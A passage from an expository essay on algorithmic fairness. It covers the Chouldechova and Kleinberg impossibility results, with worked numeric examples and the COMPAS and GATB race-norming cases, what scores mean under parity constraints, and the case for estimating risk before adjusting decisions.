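The dispute over COMPAS was about flagged defendants rather than average scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the quantities on the two sides of that dispute in one identity. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule misses. Then

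FPR = b/(1 − b) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

To derive it, start with the flagged people who have the outcome, who make up a share b(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people without the outcome. Multiplying gives the false positives as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − b gives them as a share of the people without the outcome. In the running example:

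Group A: 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.750 = 0.333

Group B: 0.389 × 0.667 × 0.429 = 0.111

Flagged people have the outcome 60% of the time in both groups, so the middle factor is the same. If the rule also flagged 75% of the cases in B, as it does in A, the false positive rate in B would be 0.194, still far below the 0.333 in A. When base rates differ, groups with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates must have different false positive rates.

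In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Both figures are probably too high, because she followed ProPublica's data processing, in which Barenstein later found an error. At these rates, a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to 2, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

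Chouldechova's result requires equal predictive values, which calibration does not guarantee. If the people above the threshold mostly score 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, the groups' predictive values can differ widely even though the scores are calibrated. So the result does not show that calibrated scores must lead to unequal error rates at every threshold, and later work used this gap.

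### Equalizing one error by withholding information

An institution that can't satisfy calibration and both balance conditions could keep calibration and equalize only the error it cares about most. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when this is possible. They measure error by x, by 1 − y, or by a weighted sum of the two. They assume that nobody can improve the scores of the group with the higher error without more data or better features, so the only way to equalize the errors is to make the other group's scores worse.

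Their method picks a random share α of the better-served group and replaces those people's scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, because the outcome occurs at the base rate in a random sample of the group. The cost moves in a straight line from its old value towards the cost of giving everyone the base rate, so

α = (higher cost − lower cost) / (cost with base-rate scores − lower cost),

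where the last two terms refer to the better-served group. Base-rate scores have the highest cost of any calibrated scores, so if the other group's cost is higher still, no solution exists.

This happens for both errors in the running example. People without the outcome have an average score of 0.333 in A and 0.244 in B. B's average would have to rise to 0.333 to match A's, but giving everyone in B that group's base rate would raise it only to 0.28. People with the outcome have an average score of 0.500 in A and 0.371 in B. A's average would have to fall to 0.371 to match B's, but giving everyone in A that group's base rate would lower it only to 0.40.

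The method does work for group A and a new group C, in which 700 people have a 10% risk and 300 have a 70% risk. C has the same 28% base rate as B, but the feature predicts the outcome better in C. People with the outcome have an average score of 0.55 in C and 0.50 in A, so their scores fall short of 1 by an average of 0.45 in C and 0.50 in A. The shortfall in C would be 0.72 if everyone there received the base rate as a score. The share of C whose scores must change is therefore α = (0.50 − 0.45)/(0.72 − 0.45), or about 18.5%. The institution draws about 185 members of C by lot and changes their scores to 0.28, which lowers the average for people with the outcome in C to 0.50, the same as in A.

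About 130 of the 185 have a 10% risk, and about 56 have a 70% risk. Together they include about 52 cases, or 28%, so the new score passes a calibration test within C. For someone who knows only that a person belongs to C and lost the draw, 0.28 is the correct estimate. But the institution also knows each person's feature value, and given that value, none of them has a 28% risk. With a threshold of 0.5, it would not flag the 56 high-risk people but would flag others in C with the same feature value.

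Hedden wants calibration so that a decision-maker can rely on the score without asking about group membership. The lottery weakens this reason. A judge who sees 0.28 for a member of C can tell that someone has withheld the accurate score, since the accurate scores are all 0.1 or 0.7, and she then has good reason to look for the missing feature in the file.

Pleiss and colleagues find the method unsatisfactory because it equalizes costs only by making predictions worse for one group, and it chooses at random which members of that group are affected. A modeller could make the scores less informative without randomizing, but the loss of accuracy would be the same. Any calibrated scores in C that average 0.50 among people with the outcome have a squared error of 0.28 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.14, up from 0.126.

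The paper tests the method on three datasets. On census records, the method equalized y between women and men while keeping the scores approximately calibrated, but the gap in x grew. Equalizing one error does not necessarily widen the gap in the other, although the paper says it does. Between A and C, the gap in x shrinks from 15.8 to 13.9 points because C started with the lower error of both kinds. The gap grows when the group whose scores are made worse already had the higher error of the other kind.

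Pleiss and colleagues compared middle-aged adults with seniors in records of heart patients, giving false negatives three times the weight of false positives. The weighted sums of the two errors were almost equal across the groups from the start. Such sums can be equal even where neither error can be equalized separately. In the running example, A and B have the same weighted sum if x gets about 1.45 times the weight of 1 − y, though A still has more of one error and B more of the other. With COMPAS scores, Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalize x between black and white defendants and found no solution, for the same reason as with A and B.

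### Approximate versions

Few institutions need exact equality, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades as the conditions loosen. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if calibration and both balance conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

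For ε = 1%, f is about 0.105. The base rates of A and B differ by more than that, so people with the outcome would need an average score of at least 0.895, far above what the feature allows. For ε = 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer restricts this example.

Matsui Smola and Smola derive an exact equation that is more useful at such tolerances. For each group, let e be the base rate minus the average score. In the running example, their equation for group A becomes

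0.12 · (x_A + 1 − y_A) = (e_A − e_B) + 0.28 · (y_A − y_B) + 0.72 · (x_A − x_B).

With the accurate scores, the left side is 0.12 × 0.833 = 0.100, and the right side is 0 + 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.100. If the institution keeps the scores calibrated and reduces the gaps in x and y to 2 points each, the right side is at most 0.02, so A's squared error would have to fall from 0.20 to 0.04. That might be possible with better features, but not by rearranging the existing scores.

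If the institution gives up calibration and closes both gaps completely, e_A − e_B must equal 0.12 · (x + 1 − y). Under independence, the difference is 0.12. Separation therefore forces a smaller difference than independence does for any score that is higher on average among people with the outcome, and the difference shrinks as prediction improves. The equation also covers the theorem of Stewart, Eva and colleagues, who replaced calibration with base-rate tracking. This weaker criterion also conflicts with separation, because it requires e_A = e_B and the proof uses only that equality.

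*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) describes the trade-off as a budget. If scores are calibrated overall, though not necessarily within groups, a weighted sum of the differences in calibration and the gaps in x and y equals the squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread across outcomes. In the running example, group A makes up 58.8% of people with the outcome and 45.5% of people without it, so the budget is 0.188 × 0.134, or about 0.025. Changing the scores without changing their accuracy can only move the budget from one kind of gap to another, and making them less accurate increases it.

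From this, Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel when added, so a small budget can still allow large violations. Elzayn and Goldin also cite Bell and colleagues (2023), who found empirically that allowing small violations can be enough to satisfy several criteria approximately, especially when the model predicts well.

### Changing what has to be equal

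Several later papers claim to reconcile calibration with fairness. They leave the theorems intact and change one of the conditions.

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibrated scores but require equal error rates only for decisions made at one threshold. Both conditions can be met if some decision rule has equal error rates across groups and, within each group, the outcome rate is at or above the threshold among the people it flags and below the threshold among everyone else. The modeller can then give each person a score equal to the outcome rate among people in the same group who received the same decision.

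With the running example and a threshold of 0.45, the rule could flag 333 of the 500 high-risk people in A, and all 200 high-risk people plus 100 low-risk people in B. It would catch 50% of cases and wrongly flag 22.2% of the others in both groups. The calibrated scores would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 0.60 (333 people) | 0.467 (300 people) |
| Score of everyone else | 0.30 (667 people) | 0.20 (700 people) |

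At a threshold of 0.5, the only solution is to flag nobody, because at most 46.7% of B's flagged members would have the outcome. The accurate scores lead to the same decisions at either threshold, so whether a reconciliation exists can depend on a choice of threshold that otherwise makes no difference.

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar's method removed the differences in error rates on COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. But it withholds information, as Pleiss and colleagues' method does. In the table, 167 people in A with a 60% risk receive a score of 0.30, and 100 people in B with a 20% risk receive 0.467. The average score among people with the outcome is still 0.45 in A and 0.33 in B, as expected from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that predictive values remain unequal and that the decisions differ from the most accurate ones.

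*Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) redefines a perfectly fair model as one that predicts the outcome in each group as often as it occurs in the data. If 20% of the women and 70% of the men in a dataset are doctors, a fair model labels 20% of the women and 70% of the men as doctors. A model that labels 15% of the women and 80% of the men as doctors exaggerates the difference. Calibration within groups implies this kind of fairness, because each group's calibrated scores average to its base rate.

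The implication holds only if each person is flagged at random with probability equal to their score. In the running example, applying a threshold of 0.5 to the accurate scores flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, although their base rates are 40% and 28%. Giving everyone their group's base rate as a score also satisfies the definition, so satisfying it doesn't prevent any of the error-rate problems that started the debate.

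Other ways around the conflict change the assumptions about outcomes. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Jung and colleagues (2020), in which people decide whether to break a law in response to the rule for punishing it. If the evidence about guilt has the same distribution in both groups, the rule that minimizes crime also equalizes error rates, but not predictive values. That assumption about evidence resembles Pfohl and colleagues' case of a disease with identical symptoms in everyone.

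Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. Suppose an outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's inputs show only whether it is above one half, so the score is 0.25 or 0.75. Suppose one group makes up 10% of people at every outcome in the lower half and 90% at every outcome in the upper half. The two groups' average outcomes are then 0.70 and 0.30, and the predictions are imperfect. Yet the scores are calibrated within each group, and everyone with the same outcome has the same score. If the outcome were yes or no, an informative score that depended only on the outcome could be calibrated only if it predicted perfectly.

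Some critics question whether a conflict between statistics is a conflict within fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu, who object that calling it an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Hedden also avoids the dilemma by denying that fairness requires equal error rates.

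## What the output means after a parity constraint

An institution that requires independence or separation must give up calibration within groups if base rates differ. Minimizing a loss under such a constraint still gives each person a definite number, as unconstrained minimization gives the risk. Depending on the constraint, that number may be a rank within a group, a measure of evidence or a share of votes. These numbers are informative, but a reader who treats them as probabilities will misjudge people in predictable ways. The calculations below again assume that training has succeeded completely, so any difference between a score and the risk comes from the constraint.

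### Independence turns scores into ranks

Suppose we line up each group's members from lowest to highest risk. The group's quantile function Q(u) gives the risk of the person at rank u, where u = 0.5 is the middle of the line. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that under independence the score with the least squared error is

s(u) = p_A · Q_A(u) + p_B · Q_B(u),

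where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. Each person's own risk is averaged with the risk of her counterpart at the same rank in the other group. Statisticians call the resulting distribution of scores a Wasserstein barycenter, because it minimizes the average squared distance that people's values have to move.

The proof has two steps. First, independence requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, and assigning those scores in order of risk minimizes the loss within each group, so people at the same rank in their groups receive the same score. Second, the best single score for everyone at a given rank is their combined outcome rate, which is the average in the formula. The second step works for any strictly proper loss, and *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for log loss.

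The theorem assumes that no two members of a group have exactly the same risk. To meet this condition with real models, Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny random number to each score before ranking, for instance one no larger than 0.00001. In the running example, this amounts to a lottery among people with the same feature value:

| Rank within the group | Risk in A | Risk in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
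| Lowest 50% (500 people) | 20% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Next 30% (300 people) | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Top 20% (200 people) | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |

A score of 0.4 means that a person is between the 50th and 80th percentile of her own group, which corresponds to a 60% risk in A and a 20% risk in B. Across both groups, the outcome occurs for exactly 40% of the people with this score (180 of 300 in A and 60 of 300 in B). The other two scores also match the outcome rates in the combined population, so an auditor who checked calibration without separating the groups would find nothing wrong. This happens whenever the formula uses the true risks, because each score is the outcome rate of the people who share it.

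Who is misjudged depends on the threshold. An official who flags scores above 0.3 will flag 300 people in B whose risk is only 20%. If the threshold is 0.5, the official will miss 300 people in A whose risk is 60%, while flagging 200 others in A who have the same feature value and got a different score only because of the lottery. An official who knows people's groups can avoid both errors by reading 0.4 as 60% in A and 20% in B, but Hedden wanted calibration to prevent this reliance on group membership.

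The score also depends on the groups' relative sizes. If A made up 90% of the population, the middle score would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. It would then be 4 percentage points too low for members of A and 36 points too high for members of B, although nobody's risk had changed.

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) splits the same solution into two steps, finding the best unconstrained prediction and then applying a separate conversion to each group. The constraint therefore adds no information about individuals and changes only the scale on which the predictions are expressed.

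Partial versions of independence change the scale less. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, let the groups' score distributions differ by up to a chosen tolerance. Depending on how the modeller measures that difference, the best adjustment caps the gap between the groups at every rank, shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, or subtracts a fixed amount from each gap and removes the small ones. With a cap of 10 points, the middle score in the example becomes 0.45 in A and 0.35 in B. An overall calibration check would now fail, because 0.45 occurs only in A, where the risk is 60%, and 0.35 occurs only in B, where the risk is 20%. Relaxing the constraint has brought the scores closer to the risks and made the remaining errors easier to detect.

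*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) requires parity only at selected thresholds or quantiles, on the grounds that full parity can distort predictions far from the point of concern. Suppose an institution wants 35% of each group to score above 0.5. The smallest adjustment that achieves this lowers the scores of 150 high-risk members of group A to 0.5 and raises the scores of 150 low-risk members of group B to just above 0.5. The other 1,700 people keep accurate scores, but a score near 0.5 now gives almost no information about risk.

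### Test scores normed within groups

American job seekers received scores of this kind in the 1980s. State employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to choose which applicants to refer to employers, and the US Employment Service converted each result into a percentile within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other). *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), explains the procedure. The offices referred applicants in order of percentile and reported the percentiles to employers without naming the group. For one family of jobs, a percentile score of 70 meant a raw score of 283 for a black applicant and 327 for a white applicant.

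Gottfredson's critical 1994 account, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, gives the conversion in the other direction. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for black applicants, the 62nd for Hispanic applicants and the 38th for everyone else. She adds that applicants never knew about the adjustment and that few employers understood it even when told.

The 1989 report's committee expected employers to misread the percentiles by assuming that applicants with the same percentile had the same raw score or would perform equally well on the job. It still recommended continuing some adjustment, because the unadjusted test would screen out many black applicants who could do the work. Congress banned adjustments by race, sex and ethnicity in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

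An independence-constrained score contains the same kind of information as a within-group percentile, but it looks like a probability rather than a rank. Readers therefore have even less reason to suspect that it compares people within a group.

### Separation turns scores into evidence

The committee also considered a weaker adjustment, which it called "performance fair". It would give workers who performed equally well on the job the same distribution of test scores, whatever their group. This is separation, with job performance as the outcome. Because the GATB predicted performance only modestly, the adjustment would have changed scores almost as much as percentiles did. According to Gottfredson, it removes a share 1 − v² of the gap between the groups' average scores, where v is the correlation between test scores and job performance, so a correlation of 0.3 would remove 91% of the gap.

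To see what a score means under separation, compare how often it occurs among people with and without the outcome. The likelihood ratio is

LR(s) = P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0).

Separation makes the top and bottom of this fraction the same in every group. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of the outcome for a person in group g with score s:

odds = b_g / (1 − b_g) · LR(s),

where b_g is the group's base rate. The score determines the second factor, and the group determines the first. In the running example the first factor is 0.667 in A and 0.389 in B, so the same score always corresponds to odds about 1.7 times as high in A:

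| Likelihood ratio | Chance in A | Chance in B | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 36.8% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 53.8% | 60.7% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 75.6% |

A separated score works like the result of a medical test. A positive result may be three times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, whichever group they belong to. But to estimate the chance that a patient has the disease, a doctor must also know how common the disease is among similar patients.

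*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) expresses the same condition through the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. When whole score distributions satisfy separation, the groups have identical ROC curves. The slope of the curve at each threshold is the likelihood ratio of the score at that threshold.

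The model still has to output a number for each likelihood ratio. If we take any score that satisfies separation and replace each value with the overall outcome rate among the people who have it, the new score still satisfies separation, because it depends only on the old one. Its expected loss is also lower, unless the two scores were already the same. The best score under separation is therefore calibrated overall, and its values are those in the last column. An output of 0.436 corresponds to a 50% chance of the outcome for someone in A and a 36.8% chance for someone in B.

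Not every row of the table can occur in the running example, where the feature has only two values. But we can still build a score from the previous section's rule with equal error rates, which flags 333 people in A and 300 in B. We give flagged people a score of 0.537 and everyone else 0.249. The average risk among people with the higher score is 60% in A and 46.7% in B, and among those with the lower score it is 30% in A and 20% in B. An official who flags people with scores above 50% would therefore flag 300 people in B whose average risk is below that threshold.

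The GATB data also show that stronger evidence of good work doesn't always mean a higher chance of it. The National Academies report results for 91 white and 45 black carpenters, whom the researchers divided into good and poor workers by their supervisors' ratings. Among white carpenters, 60 of 71 good workers and 9 of 20 poor ones passed the test, so passing had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Among black carpenters, 8 of 16 good workers and 5 of 29 poor ones passed, for a ratio of 2.9. Passing was stronger evidence of good work for black carpenters, but only 62% of those who passed were good workers, compared with 87% of the white carpenters who passed, because a smaller share of black carpenters had good ratings. The samples are small, the cutoffs are arbitrary, and the comparison takes the supervisors' ratings at face value.

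Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. This makes the numerator of a decision's likelihood ratio the same across groups, but the denominator depends on the false positive rate, which can still differ. The same decision can therefore be stronger evidence in one group than in another, so knowing that a model satisfies equal opportunity isn't enough to convert its output into a probability.

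### A penalty moves each score by a known amount

In practice, modellers often add a penalty to the loss instead of demanding exact parity. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, treat the two forms as equivalent, since a limit on unfairness corresponds to some penalty weight λ. A simple version penalizes the difference between the groups' mean scores m_A and m_B:

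average log loss + λ · |m_A − m_B|.

While A's mean is higher, training can reduce the penalty by lowering scores in A or raising them in B. Consider someone in A with risk r and score f. She has the same weight as anyone else in the average loss, but a weight 1/p_A times as large in her group's mean. A small increase in her score therefore adds λ/p_A times that increase to the penalty, relative to her own log loss. At the best score, the slope of the log loss and the slope of the penalty cancel:

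(f − r) / [f(1 − f)] + λ/p_A = 0.

Rearranging, and repeating the argument for B with the opposite sign, we get

In group A: f = r − (λ/p_A) · f(1 − f)

In group B: f = r + (λ/p_B) · f(1 − f)

With λ = 0.1 and groups of equal size, λ/p is 0.2. A true risk of 60% is then reported as about 55% in A and 65% in B. The next table gives the scores for other penalties:

| λ | A, 20% risk | A, 60% risk | B, 20% risk | B, 60% risk | Gap in mean scores |
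|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 12.0 points |
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 57.6% | 21.7% | 62.3% | 8.2 points |
| 0.10 | 17.2% | 55.1% | 23.6% | 64.6% | 4.3 points |
| 0.154 | 15.9% | 52.3% | 25.9% | 66.8% | 0 points |

Increasing λ beyond about 0.154 changes nothing, because the two groups' mean scores are already equal. Their score distributions still differ, so the scores do not satisfy independence. Each of the four scores in the last row occurs in only one group, so anyone who knows which scores occur in which group can infer a person's group from her score.

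The adjustment depends on λ/p, so it is larger for smaller groups. If B were 10% of the population, a λ of 0.05 would almost close the gap. A true risk of 60% would appear as 59% in A and 70% in B, and a true risk of 20% as 19% in A and 31% in B.

*Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, 2019) solves the equation for f and extends the solution to models that do not receive the group. The adjustment then depends on how strongly the features suggest each group. In the running example, 71% of people with the high feature value are in A, so a penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers all their scores from 60% to 57.9%. Most people with the low value are in B, so the same penalty raises their scores from 20% to 20.8%. Each score is wrong by the same amount in both groups, so the scores still satisfy sufficiency. But the gap in means shrinks only to 11.1 points, compared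 with 4.3 when the model received the group.

Wei and colleagues also propose a version in which the data owner changes the recorded outcomes so that their rate at each x equals the adjusted score. Someone else can then train an ordinary model on the altered records. If they also test it on altered records, it will appear perfectly calibrated within groups, because it accurately predicts the altered outcomes. Only a comparison with the original outcomes would reveal the adjustment.

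The meaning of the output also depends on the penalty used. Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, observed that a classifier with equal flagging rates at one threshold can lose this equality when the threshold changes, so they penalized differences between the groups' entire score distributions. This pushes the scores towards ranks as well as towards equal means. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) penalizes differences in true positive rates, but its penalty can keep falling after the rates become equal. At extremely large penalties, the loss is lowest when everyone in one group receives 0 and everyone in the other groups receives 1, so the "probability" shows only whether a person belongs to that one group.

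The analyst, not the data, determines λ in every case. Panero and colleagues make this explicit by treating all predictions as conditional on λ, though they omit it from their notation. Pfohl and colleagues trained their clinical models with ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10. A patient could have ten different scores from the same records and outcomes, and no one could convert any of them to a risk without knowing which λ had produced it.

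### Vote shares and fair representations

Many methods constrain only the final decisions. A prominent one is the reductions approach, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to outcomes with several classes. The approach replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes carry more weight than others. In each round, the algorithm trains a classifier under the current weights, measures how far its decisions violate the constraint, and adjusts the weights to discourage that violation. For each decision, the institution draws one of the resulting classifiers at random.

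The average output of the collection is a number between 0 and 1, but it is the share of classifiers that vote to flag a person. In the running example, the most accurate rule with equal flagging rates flags 20% of each group. In B it flags all 200 high-risk people. In A it flags 200 of the 500 high-risk people, so each of them has a 40% chance. The averages are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
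| 20% risk | 0 | 0 |
| 60% risk | 0.4 | 1 |

The rule flags every high-risk person in B because a 60% risk is enough to justify a flag, not because the outcome is certain. If some people in B had a 90% risk, all the classifiers would flag them too, giving them the same vote share of 1. Vote shares describe how the rule behaves under one weighting of false positives against false negatives. If that weighting changes, even ranking people by vote share may not help, since people with very different risks can have the same share.

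Zhang and colleagues also derive a smoother version by rewarding randomness in the classifier. Its output varies gradually with risk, but how gradually depends on a setting called the temperature. Even with no active fairness constraint, a person with a 60% risk receives an output of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.55 at a temperature of 1.

Fair representations remove information about the group from the features before ordinary training. For example, *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) moves each group's data to a common distribution and fits a standard logistic regression. The model estimates the chance of the outcome given the transformed features, so its scores can be calibrated overall. But the scores also satisfy independence, because they depend only on features with the same distribution in both groups.

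How much information the transformation preserves depends on whether it uses group membership. Suppose we code the low feature value as 0 and the high value as 1, and average the two groups' values rank by rank. The new feature is 0 for the lowest 50% of each group, 0.5 for the next 30% and 1 for the top 20%. Ordinary training on this feature gives scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the same scores that independence-constrained training produced.

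A transformation that does not use the group has to discard the feature, because high values are more common in A and any trace of the original value would leave some information about the group. The best remaining score is 0.34 for everyone. Richer data may contain useful information that is unrelated to group membership, which a group-blind transformation can keep. Chen and Wu warn that independence alone does not require keeping this information, since a company that scored applicants at random would also satisfy independence.

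### Recalibration within groups

An analyst with outcome records can try to turn a constrained score back into a chance. Recalibration means estimating, on held-out data, the outcome rate that corresponds to each score and replacing the score by that rate. If she does this separately in each group, the new score is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g).

For the independence-constrained scores, this changes 0.4 to 0.6 in group A and to 0.2 in group B, and leaves the other scores unchanged. Everyone gets their original score back, and the lottery no longer affects the scores. The group means return to 0.40 and 0.28, so the scores no longer satisfy the constraint. In general, the averaged quantile function rises wherever either group's risk rises, so two people in the same group with different risks never share a score. Readers can't see those risks in the constrained scores, but the information needed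 to recover them is not lost.

The same is true of the penalty on mean scores, because the adjusted score still rises with risk within each group. If the model is as good as we have assumed, an analyst who knows λ and the groups' shares can recover the risk without outcome data. For example, a score of 55.1% in A corresponds to a risk of 0.551 + 0.2 × 0.551 × 0.449, which is 60%. With a real model, she would need to check the result against outcomes, because the scores also contain ordinary estimation errors.

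Recalibration may recover less information about individual risk after a separation constraint. In the two-score example, it makes the scores correct on average in each group, but A's unflagged pool and B's flagged pool still mix people with 20% and 60% risks, and nobody can distinguish them using only the scores.

Methods that constrain decisions or discard features usually lose information by pooling people with different risks. If an institution stored only the decisions from the reductions example, recalibration in A would give flagged people 60% and everyone else 35%, because the unflagged pool mixes 300 high-risk people with 500 low-risk ones. Averaging the classifiers' votes would preserve more information but would still pool people whom every classifier treated alike. For the group-blind representation that discarded the feature, recalibration could offer only the base rates, 40%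 in A and 28% in B. All these estimates are calibrated, but they are coarser than an unconstrained model's.

The recalibration method also matters. Pfohl and colleagues estimated outcome rates in each group by fitting a logistic regression on the logarithm of the score. They used the fitted curves to measure miscalibration, but the same curves could supply corrected scores. Such a curve cannot fit group B's pattern under independence, where the outcome rate is 20% at scores of both 0.2 and 0.4 and then jumps to 60%. Estimating the outcome rate separately at each score can capture this pattern, but it requires data from more people.

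### What to publish beside a constrained score

Before readers can interpret a constrained score, the institution must publish the outcome rate for each score in each group, with the number of people it is based on and its margin of error, all calculated from people whose records were not used in training. An overall calibration curve is not enough, because the best scores under independence or separation are calibrated overall but mislead readers about both groups. In the independence example, the essential entry shows that a score of 0.4 corresponds to an outcome rate of 60% in group A and 20% in group B.

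The institution should also explain how the score was made. It should name the recorded outcome, the constraint and its tolerance or λ, and state whether the model receives the group and whether chance affects anyone's score. If the output is a vote share, the institution should say so and give the costs for which the classifiers were trained. It should also report each group's share of the population, because a change in those shares can change what a score means. Panero and colleagues warn that a fairness penalty is likely to make confidence intervals for a model's coefficients artificially narrow. Even a precise estimate of a constrained quantity may be far from the risk.

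The National Research Council's committee had a similar concern about the GATB and objected to reporting percentiles without the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. But with that information, an employer could have reversed the adjustment. Similarly, anyone who has a published conversion table and knows a person's group can replace a score of 0.4 with 60% or 20%, depending on the group, and act on that instead. If the institution withholds the table, the scores stay equal across groups when people use them, but only because those people do not know what the scores mean.

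## The argument for estimating first and adjusting the decision

An institution does not have to choose between publishing a conversion table and withholding it if it trains its model only to predict the outcome and puts its equity goal into the decision rule. The argument for working in this order has four premises:

1. A predicted probability is there to estimate an outcome.
2. A parity constraint in training moves it away from the best available estimate.
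3. An institution can meet any equity goal about who gets selected at least as well by changing the decision rule.
4. Other people need the estimate for other purposes.

If all four hold, fairness should enter at the decision.

An institution could reject the first premise by publishing ranks or points and making no claim about chances. Once it reports a 20% chance of default, though, readers will take the number as an estimate of default. (Label bias raises a harder problem, since a good estimate of the recorded outcome may be a poor estimate of the one people care about.)

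The second premise holds because a constraint only removes options, so the lowest expected loss with it can't be below the lowest without it. With a strictly proper loss, the constrained minimum is higher unless the true risks already satisfy the constraint. In the running example, the best scores under independence have an average squared error of 0.200, against 0.188 for the accurate scores. The whole difference comes from the 600 people who score 0.4 under independence but have a risk of 0.2 or 0.6. With limited data, a constrained model may still beat a badly fitted unconstrained one, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost in practice.

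Estimates may also be needed for purposes other than the original decision. If the outcome is an illness, a hospital preparing for patients should expect 400 cases in group A and 280 in group B, but the independence-constrained scores predict 340 in each. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler et al., 2022) describes a university department that predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure of how often others cite their work. The department interviews the 10% of applicants with the highest predictions, and it could also offer career support to the 10% of employees with the lowest. If it raised one group's predictions to interview more of its members, and then used the same model for the support programme, the adjustment would move members of that group down the list for help.

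That leaves the premise about equity goals, which needs a proof.

### Why the best rule ranks by risk within each group

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, state the conclusion in one sentence: "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, call this equity irrelevance. They imagine a planner who has places for only a fixed share of the population and wants to give them to people who will do well, such as productive workers or borrowers who will repay. She chooses t(g, x), the probability that someone in group g with features x gets a place, to maximize

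Σ ψ_g · r(x, g) · t(g, x) · P(g, x).

Here P(g, x) is the share of the population in group g with features x, r(x, g) is their chance of the good outcome, and ψ_g is the weight the planner gives to good outcomes in group g. A planner who cares about equity gives the disadvantaged group a larger weight.

A place for someone in group g adds ψ_g · r(x, g) to the total. The planner should therefore rank everyone by this product and admit people from the top until the places run out. If the last person admitted has weighted value v, the rule admits people in group g whose chance exceeds v/ψ_g. For example, with v = 0.6 and weights of 1 and 1.5, the thresholds are 60% and 40%. The weights change these thresholds but not r(x, g), which remains her best estimate.

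Whatever mix of groups a planner wants, she can expect the most good outcomes by filling each group's places with the members most likely to have a good outcome. If a rule gives a place to one member of a group and refuses another with a higher chance, swapping them raises the expected number of good outcomes without changing the number of places for each group. A model trained under a parity constraint cannot improve on this, because its scores come from the same features.

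In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues started from a parity requirement and asked which decisions would then be best. Rambachan and colleagues report that the best rule was again a threshold for each group, whether the requirement was equal selection rates, equal selection rates among people who share certain legitimate attributes, or equal false positive rates. For false positive rates, this is because flagging someone with risk r adds 1 − r to the expected false positives and r to the expected cases caught. For a given number of expected false positives in a group, the institution therefore catches the most cases by flagging the people with the highest risk.

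These thresholds are optimal only given the parity requirement, which may itself cause harm. In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) describes an analysis of the COMPAS data by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues. They found that under equal detention rates, released defendants would commit more violent crimes than under the unconstrained rule, and courts would detain more people who would not have committed a violent crime.

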